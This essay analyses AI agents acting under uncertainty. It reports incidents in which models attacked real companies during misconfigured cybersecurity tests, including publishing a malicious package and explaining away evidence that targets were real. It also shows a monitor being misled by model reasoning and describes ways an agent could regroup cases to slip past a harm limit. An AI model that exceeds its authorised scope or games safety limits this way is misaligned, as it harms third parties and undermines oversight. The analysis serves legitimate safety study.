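A high score also does not show that an agent's world model is good. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the city's blocks in 75 percent of frames in Bank Heist, DreamerV3 scored 850 on average and STORM scored 43. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the city gates, rob the nearest banks and move on to the next city, which kept it away from most of the uncertainty. But its world model handled missing information worse than STORM's did. On average, DreamerV3's predictions were less accurate when they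 started from a frame with hidden blocks than when they started from a clear one, which was not true of STORM's.

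## AI models that took real computer systems for simulated ones

The fireball game's controller trained in a simulation and failed in the real game. Conversely, in 2026 some AI models mistook the real internet for a simulation. They were taking cybersecurity tests called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve secret data. The same action would be a real intrusion if the system belonged to someone outside the test.

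### The incidents

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth and studied the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. One outside company had built all the tests. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

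Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. An unreleased research model entered an unrelated company's system. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to end the task with a command that did not work, and later entered a third party's machine.

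Other developers had similar cases. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration during testing by a company called Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google had been one of the few leading developers with no known lapse of this kind until September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the models reportedly retrieved no information.

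In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

### Real or simulated

In the tests with the faulty set-up, the hidden variable was whether the systems outside the exercise were real or simulated. Like the crack in the pier, it stayed the same for the whole task. Unlike a bridge collapse, damage to a real company may leave no sign that the model can see, so an attack that seems to go well is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

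Suppose that attacking gains 1 unit of utility if the systems are simulated and loses L units if they are real, and that stopping is worth 0. If p is the probability that they are real, attacking is worth:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L

This is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + L).

| Loss if real (L) | Break-even probability of "real" | Value of attacking if p is 5% | Value of attacking if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
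| 10 | 9.1% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99% | −4.05 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | −49.05 | −9.01 |

Anthropic's researchers later paused copies of the Mythos 5 transcript and questioned the model. At one point it put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most. If a real intrusion is 1,000 times as bad as completing an exercise is good, both probabilities are far too high to justify attacking.

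One piece of evidence can reverse the choice. Let L be 1,000, and suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the systems are real, which is reasonable if it has been told that there is no internet access. Attacking is then worth 0.90. If the model sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the probability that the systems are real rises to 0.99 percent, and the value of attacking falls to −8.91. Evidence about ten times as likely would also reverse the choice, as would four independent clues that were each twice as likely.

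Asking someone who knows the answer would be worth up to 0.10 before the clue and up to 0.99 after it.

### How the models read the evidence

Mythos 5 received many clues that the systems were real. Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only 1 percent of its steps. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

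The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It interpreted 31 percent of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece interpreted 66 percent that way.

A perfect simulation of the internet would look exactly like the real one, so no evidence could distinguish them. But few people would build such a simulation for a test, so its starting probability should be very low. Suppose an ordinary simulation starts at 99.98 percent, and a perfect simulation and the real internet start at 0.01 percent each. Evidence that rules out an ordinary simulation leaves the other two equally likely, so the probability of the real internet rises to 50 percent. The models instead transferred their confidence in an ordinary simulation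 to a perfect one.

The models had also been right at first. Mythos 5's original target was simulated, and Anthropic thinks the model therefore assumed the internet connection it found later was simulated too, but a simulated target is little evidence about whether the systems beyond it are real.

Training may have encouraged this mistake, since many training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards thinking it is in one. Training might also never provide the evidence needed to tell a real system from a simulated one, like the data in Young's example of a hidden bit. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025 percent of its training episodes because it believed its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a version of the model with more training on respecting boundaries showed less biased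 reasoning.

### Wrong beliefs and recklessness

A model that attacks a real company may have a wrong belief about its target, or it may be reckless given what it believes. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now describes two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way favours continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

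To separate the two, the researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. If the models attacked only because they wrongly believed the target was simulated, evidence that it was real should have stopped them.

At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model went outside the exercise in about 45 percent of re-runs with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing the package there, and in 22 percent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

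The research model's belief about whether the situation was real had more effect on its behaviour. In the original run, it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. It stopped in every run when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted a statement that it was simulated.

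Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the test network could reach the company's website and the names matched.

| Model | How its reasoning described the target | What stopped it in re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An explicit statement that the host was real |
| Research model | A copy of the internet, until it recognised a company | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
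| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

For Opus 4.7, the hidden variable therefore needs a third value, "real, with permission". When researchers asked, the model's answers averaged a 25 percent probability that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. At that probability, attacking is worthwhile only if the harm to an unrelated company is less than three times the benefit of finishing the task. Opus 4.7 was probably wrong to think it had permission, but even if its estimate was right, attacking was reckless.

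This reasoning assumes that the models' stated probabilities reflect what they believed, which is questionable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic calls these results inconclusive. The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also affected its actions. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of re-runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 percent after three more turns.

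Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. It then built simulated versions of the test and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation. Since they were right, the results are limited evidence about what they would do to a real company.

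### Preparing for the worst plausible theory

More training may improve how a model interprets evidence, but a developer may want protection before then. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if it might be too harmful. The paper compares this to consulting a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the correct member may lose. Adopting the highest estimate of harm from any member would never underestimate the danger, but one eccentric member could block everything. The guardrail therefore uses only the estimates of members whose theories are still plausible given the evidence.

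Write P(τ | data) for the probability of theory τ after seeing the data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. For any action x, the bound is then:

P(harm | x, true theory, data) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, data) among the theories kept

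If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value, so the guardrail is unlikely to discard that theory.

Suppose "real" starts at 1 percent and the developer wants the bound to hold with 95 percent probability. Then α must be below 0.0005, say 0.0004. If evidence later lowers the probability of "real" to 0.05 percent, the guardrail still keeps that theory. Under that theory the attack would almost certainly do harm, so the guardrail blocks it. A guardrail that averaged over the theories would put the risk at about 0.05 percent and, with a limit of 1 percent, would allow the attack.

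The bound requires the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero. It also requires someone to define harm and a computer to calculate the probabilities correctly. That calculation is infeasible for a detailed model of the world. Bengio and colleagues hope neural networks can approximate it, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation.

They also prove a simpler bound for data that are independent draws from a fixed source. After enough data, it is safe to rely on the theory with the highest value of P(τ | data) × P(harm | x, τ, data). But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they are rarely independent draws.

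### The exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is one theory. Individual payouts vary randomly around the average. If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent therefore has to seek high payouts while avoiding those above the limit, much as a company's pursuit of profit may conflict with safety.

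The experiment included 10,000 games of up to 25 plays for each guardrail. With a small α, the guardrail based on the plausible theories blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

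The experiment does not show that the cautious method beats averaging, but the test favoured averaging because the researchers drew each hidden list from exactly the distribution the agent assumed at the start. The cautious bound also covers agents whose starting probabilities are badly wrong, as long as those agents assign the truth some probability.

A guardrail can still allow harm if its risk limit is too high. Even a guardrail that had the true list allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10 percent risk on each play, because the chance of at least one explosion in 25 plays at that risk is 93 percent.

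### Handing risky decisions to an advisor

An agent doesn't learn whether an action was dangerous just from having it blocked. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can ask for help instead. The difficulty is traps, her term for states that permanently lower the reward the agent can get. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in every round and another leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent does not know which is which, it can find out only by risking the trap, so no learning method does well in both possible worlds.

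Kosoy gives the agent a third option: it can let an advisor choose the action and watch what happens. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe; otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose. The agent removes hypotheses once their probability falls below a cutoff.

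The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task, so an agent that always delegated might earn little. The agent learns from each delegation because the hypotheses predict different actions by the advisor.

Kosoy proves that if the agent plans for roughly H rounds, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, it needs about 10 times as many delegations, and the bound on its average loss per round falls to a tenth. But doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the bound on the loss, and a realistic model of the world would need an enormous number of hypotheses. *New paper* (2019), an announcement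 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It adds that, under certain assumptions, the method also stops the agent from tampering with its own reward or with the advice it receives.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, any learning method either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that small risks add up over many steps, so the agent's total extra risk must shrink towards zero as the task gets longer.

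### Applying both methods to the incidents

Either method could have prevented the intrusions, but only if the agent or guardrail kept "real" on its list. To do so, a guardrail has to evaluate the evidence independently of the model. Suppose that the guardrail in the earlier example relied on Mythos 5's interpretation of the evidence, and that the model presented each real clue as twice as likely in a simulation. Five such clues would lower the probability of "real" from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, and the guardrail would discard that possibility. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not.

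Delegation would have needed a well-informed advisor. The instructions said that there was no internet access, and a tester who believed them might have approved the attack. As an advisor, that tester would fail Kosoy's first condition. To be well informed, the advisor would have had to check the actual connection or ask the company that owned the target.

A working way to end the task would probably have helped. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When Anthropic let the research model end the task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target.

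Caution leads to needless refusals. Suppose an agent faces 2,000 tasks like those above. One involves real systems, but the agent can never tell from the evidence which one. Attacking gains the agent 1 in each simulated task and loses it 1,000 in the real one. Asking an advisor loses it 0.01 per task.

| Policy | Harmless attacks refused | Real intrusions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack | 0 | 1 | 999 |
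| Block while "real" is plausible | 1,999 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an advisor who checks | 0 | 0 | 1,979 |
| Ask an advisor who trusts the instructions | 0 | 1 | 979 |

With these numbers, the guardrail refuses 1,999 harmless attacks to prevent one intrusion and does worse than no guardrail. If the intrusion carried a penalty of 10,000 instead, always attacking would score −8,001 and refusing would be better. Bengio and colleagues list finding a limit on such overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as one possible solution.

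Asking is a small burden here because one answer applies to the whole task. The burden would be greater in a test like the AI Security Institute's, where internet access was intentional, because the agent might need to ask about each new system it reached.

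## Goals and safety limits written for an earlier world model

Anthropic's models came across new facts in the middle of a task. AI systems also gain knowledge between tasks, long after developers have set their goals and safety limits. A developer can change the network itself by training it further or releasing a newer version. A model can also search documents or read notes it saved in earlier sessions, which adds information without changing the network. A written limit such as "refuse any action with more than a 2 percent chance of harm" can stay the same through any of these changes. It then applies to probabilities that the people who wrote it never saw.

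### A 2 percent limit over 1,000 cases

Suppose an agent with that limit faces 1,000 cases, and its model gives each one a 1 percent chance of harm. The agent acts in all of them, and the expected number of harms is 10. If a refined model shows that harm is certain in 10 cases and impossible in the other 990, the limit blocks those 10 and the agent does no harm. Genetic screening for abacavir worked in much the same way.

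Now suppose the coarse model gives every case a 3 percent chance of harm, so the limit blocks all 1,000. A refinement divides them into 500 cases at 1.9 percent and 500 at 4.1 percent, which still average 3 percent. The same limit now allows the agent to act in the safer half, so the expected number of harms rises from 0 to 9.5 even though the model has improved.

If rᵢ is the chance of harm in case i, then:

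Expected harm allowed = Σ rᵢ, summed over the cases where rᵢ ≤ 0.02

Splitting a group of cases can change this sum only because the cut-off makes the sum depend on whether each part falls above or below 2 percent.

Whether the extra 9.5 harms are a failure depends on why somebody chose the 2 percent limit. It may have been chosen as the point where an action's expected harm equals its benefit. This would be the case if each action gains 1 unit of utility, whether or not it does harm, and each harm loses 50. In the first example, the refinement then raises the value of following the rule from 500 to 990. In the second, it raises the value from 0 to 500 − 9.5 × 50 = 25. By Good's theorem, a correct refinement can't lower the expected value here, because following the limit means choosing the best action under each model.

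But suppose that a harm actually causes a loss of 200, so the limit should have been 0.5 percent. While every case was at 3 percent, the mistake made no difference, because either limit would have blocked everything. After the refinement, the 2 percent limit allows 500 actions with a total value of −1,400. A badly chosen limit can seem to work for years because no case falls in the range where it is wrong, then fail when a better model moves cases into that range.

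### Choosing what the limit permits

If an agent chooses how finely to describe its cases, it can partly control what the limit allows. Suppose harm is certain in 30 of 1,000 cases, and the agent can tell which ones.

| How the agent groups the cases | Actions allowed | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 together, at 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Each case separately | 970 | 0 |
| 970 safe cases pooled with 19 harmful ones, at 1.9%; the other 11 separate | 989 | 19 |

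The 1.9 percent in the last row is a correct average, but the agent gets it by ignoring information it has. It could also split a task with a 3 percent risk into two steps of about 1.5 percent each, and both would pass.

An agent could do this without intending to deceive. Training that rewards finished tasks may favour whichever descriptions get tasks past the limit, much as Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.

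One fix is to require the agent to use everything it knows about each case, preferably with a separate guardrail doing the calculation. This rules out pooling, but the agent can still avoid learning which cases are harmful. In the 1 percent example, it is allowed to act in all 1,000 cases only until someone identifies the 10 harmful ones. If each harm loses 50 units, identifying them is worth 490 units, so developers have good reason to order the check themselves.

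A limit on total expected harm is harder to get around by regrouping, because the expected harm from a fixed set of actions is the same however they are grouped. The pooled 989 cases therefore count as 19 expected harms. The next table compares the 2 percent limit with a limit of 10 expected harms over all 1,000 cases, for an agent that acts as often as each limit allows.

| Chance of harm | Actions, 2% limit | Expected harms, 2% limit | Actions, total limit | Expected harms, total limit |
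|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every case | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Certain in 10, impossible in 990 | 990 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3% in every case | 0 | 0 | 333 | 9.99 |
| 1.9% in half, 4.1% in half | 500 | 9.5 | 512 | 9.99 |

Under the total limit, expected harm hardly changes when the model improves, and in the 3 percent example the agent gets more work done for the same harm. But all copies of the agent must share one count, or each copy will start with a fresh allowance. The limit also doesn't distinguish between harms that happen one at a time and harms that happen all at once.

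The second row shows another weakness. The total limit lets the agent take ten actions that it knows will do harm. An agent that weighed harms against gains would skip them if each gained 1 and lost 50. The case is harder if the agent can't skip them separately and has to act everywhere or nowhere. It then matters whether ten expected harms become worse once the agent knows who will suffer them.

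### Identified and statistical victims

Philosophers have argued about this question mostly in connection with medicine and rescue. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* gives Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987, as an example of an identified victim. People sent her family $700,000. Its example of a statistical victim is whoever will be in a serious car accident tomorrow, going by past traffic records. People tend to give more to help identified victims, even when the same money could save more statistical ones.

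*Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) starts from the idea that some wrongs are done to a particular person. Someone who feeds you contaminated meat or ignores your SOS wrongs you. With a statistical victim, it is less clear whom the agent wrongs, if anyone. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare, 2016) defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody. Hare argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals may together make up a dealing with a group.

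Johann Frick reached a similar position in his 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk*. Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an action is right only if the agent could justify it to each person affected, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. Frick measures each person's complaint by their prospects before the choice, a view called ex ante contractualism.

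In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless someone produces a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one. Full health counts as 10 and death as 0.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths | Expected value for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 | 9.99 |
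| 3 | 1,000 named children die | 1,000 | 0 for those named, 10 for the rest |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1 because it gives every child better prospects, and the agent could tell each child this. He prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3 because nobody could truthfully say the same to the named children. Yet vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected number of deaths.

### The lost test results

Rüger adds another vaccine. Tests have found exactly 1,000 children with a gene that makes the vaccine useless, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between results and names. As far as anyone knows, each child has a 0.1 percent risk, so Frick's view permits the vaccine. If someone restores the database, the same vaccine becomes vaccine 3, which Frick's view forbids when vaccine 1 is available. The refinement changes the verdict even though the same children would die in both cases.

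Frick discusses a closely related case in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive. He thinks giving the vaccine without testing is then permissible, because there are limits to what anyone must spend on finding out.

On Frick's view, the information can leave every child with worse prospects. While the database is broken, each child's prospects have an expected value of 9.99. If someone repairs it before the choice, every child gets vaccine 1, which is worth 8. The same was true of Ada and Ben, who did better if the laboratory kept quiet.

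The loss comes from having to give everyone the same vaccine. If doctors could give vaccine 1 to the 1,000 children with the gene and the other vaccine to the rest, the average would be 9.998. Doctors who prescribe abacavir can choose by gene in this way, because carriers can take another drug.

### Objections to giving names moral weight

Rüger argues that the names should make no difference. Suppose there are two vaccines of the new kind, each useless for a different, unknown group of 1,000 children. The agent has no reason to prefer either, so it picks one at random. It then learns the names of the children its vaccine will fail to protect. Switching would only hold a second lottery, which the children whom the other vaccine can't protect would lose. If the names are no reason to switch, it is hard to see how they made the first vaccine worse.

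In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. A shot at the one weak box would kill the person inside. Shots at the 25 strong boxes would crack the glass and disfigure each occupant, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. The agent has to choose between one shot at the weak box and 25 shots at the strong ones.

If the agent can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism protects her, because her death outweighs any number of lesser injuries. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore favours shooting at the weak box and killing the person inside. Rüger objects that this lets many small injuries outweigh a death, which contractualism was meant to prevent.

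Frick also argues directly for favouring identified people. An accident has trapped a miner called Jones, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 to 1 percent, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has as strong a complaint as someone facing certain death. His *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* examines Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler's claim that identified people should get no priority because all lives have equal worth.

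Frick concedes that his theory goes too far when the numbers are large. With 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 deaths on average, and Frick would decide that case by other moral principles. Rüger adds that the argument favours Jones because his risk is higher, not because anyone knows who he is. The argument therefore can't explain why restoring a database should change what is permissible.

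The argument from the two vaccines is difficult for Frick to answer. If it succeeds, the 2 percent limit already allowed something equally bad before the refinement. When the agent learned which cases the ten harms were in, they became avoidable but no worse. Frick's point about expensive tests is still useful for deciding how much effort the agent should put into identifying such cases.

### When chance has not yet picked a victim

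In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka proposes weighting a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by each person's own chance of suffering it. Under this proposal, restoring the database makes no difference, because it was already certain that 1,000 children would die.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, agrees that names are irrelevant but thinks real chance matters. In a series of examples that began with Otsuka, a government has two ways to stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. One costs a Florida man, Bob Johnson, his leg. The other puts 40 million Californians at risk, in one of four ways:

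| Danger in California | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Is the victim already determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust that kills the one person with a certain gene | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| A random wheel that picks one person | 1 | 100% | No |
| A separate random gun aimed at each person | 1 | 63% | No |
| A gas that kills everyone or no one | 1 | 1 in 40 million | No |

In the dust case, the person with the gene faces certain death, whether or not anyone can identify them. Steuwer gives that person's complaint full weight, and it outweighs Bob's leg. In the wheel case, no particular person faces more than a 1 in 40 million risk, so Steuwer would choose California.

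The gas case is a problem for any view that weighs complaints by the chance that someone dies. That chance is tiny, so the complaint gets almost no weight, although the expected number of deaths is the same as in the wheel case. Steuwer concludes that such a view can't treat equal expected losses alike unless it lets small complaints add up.

On Steuwer's view, the right choice depends on physics. If quantum events drive the wheel, the victim is already determined under de Broglie-Bohm theory but not under standard quantum mechanics, and in quantum equilibrium no observation can show which theory is right. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

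In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) defends some priority for people who certainly exist. In one example, an agent must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, because if it is empty, firing the revolver would have risked a real person's life for nobody's benefit.

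The same reasoning seems to favour destroying a box that might hold 100 people. Zameska replies that this follows because contractualism does not add up complaints, and accepts that critics may use this result against contractualism.

Others look for a compromise. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. Francis rejects the most popular versions of both views and argues that preventing a small risk to very many people should sometimes come before saving a few from certain harm.

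### When the goal no longer fits the model

In the vaccine and comet examples, refining the model gives better predictions of who will live, die or lose a leg, but the possible outcomes stay the same. A goal that assigns values to those outcomes therefore still makes sense under the new model. Other changes to a model can alter the outcome categories. For example, a 5 percent limit on "reactions" to abacavir would have stopped doctors from prescribing the drug if "reactions" meant those the doctors diagnosed (7.8 percent of control patients), but not if it meant only confirmed reactions (2.7 percent).

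*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens when an agent's new world model lacks the categories used to define its goal. An ontology here is the set of states or objects that a model contains. Suppose programmers give an agent a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms as distinct objects, its utility function is undefined. The agent can predict what its actions will do but can't tell which results are better.

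Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that change. The agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U₀ be the utility function on the old states. The translation φ gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The new utility is then the average:

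U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

To find φ, the method looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models as interchangeable as possible. It translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It makes the same comparison in the other direction and also compares what the agent would see. It then chooses the translations with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

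### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation that his program found was:

| New square | Matching old square |
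|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (about 50%) or 3 (about 50%) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Under this translation, the new right end is worth 1 and every other square is worth 0, which is what most people would expect the goal to mean.

This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. A safety rule about the middle of the corridor would be harder. Suppose the programmers had banned old square 3 because it had a trapdoor. The translation would ban new square 4 and give the new middle square a 50 percent chance of being forbidden. With a 2 percent limit, the agent would have to avoid both squares and could no longer reach the right end from the left. The translation compares only the structure of the two models, so it can't locate a trapdoor that neither model includes.

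De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. His program started from random guesses and found several different solutions, and he reported the best from ten runs. An agent that settled on a worse one could end up with a different goal. He suggests that programmers might translate the goal into a whole family of possible models before they turn the agent on, but they would have to anticipate the kinds of model it might adopt.

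### Describing the goal so that the agent can find it

In Hibbard's (2012) *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first learns a model of its environment, rather than starting with a fixed old one, and then calculates utility from it. The designers can't know in advance what the model will contain, so they describe what they care about and leave the agent to find the matching part of the model. For example, they might identify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs.

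Hibbard's main aim was to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Other researchers had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an agent rewarded for what it observes would use the box to give itself perfect scores. Hibbard compares a better agent to a dog owner who can't see the dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about the dogs, not about seeing pictures of happy dogs, and so has a reason to avoid being fooled.

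The approach requires designers to know something about the environment beforehand. If a description matches nothing in the learned model, the agent either fails or keeps searching. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

Matching can also go wrong later. Hibbard's agent uses the single model that best explains its history, and he expects many agents to keep learning after their initial training. When new evidence makes another model the best explanation, the agent has to match its descriptions again to the new model, and they may then refer to something different.

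Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* describes several possible results of such a change. An agent might lose its understanding of the world and become harmless, keep pursuing old goals that no longer fit, or reinterpret its goals in a dangerous way, and developers might not notice until something goes wrong. Repeating old tests may not reveal the change. In the corridor, an agent could pass every test at the two ends, where the translation is clear, and still treat the middle square in a way its programmers never intended.
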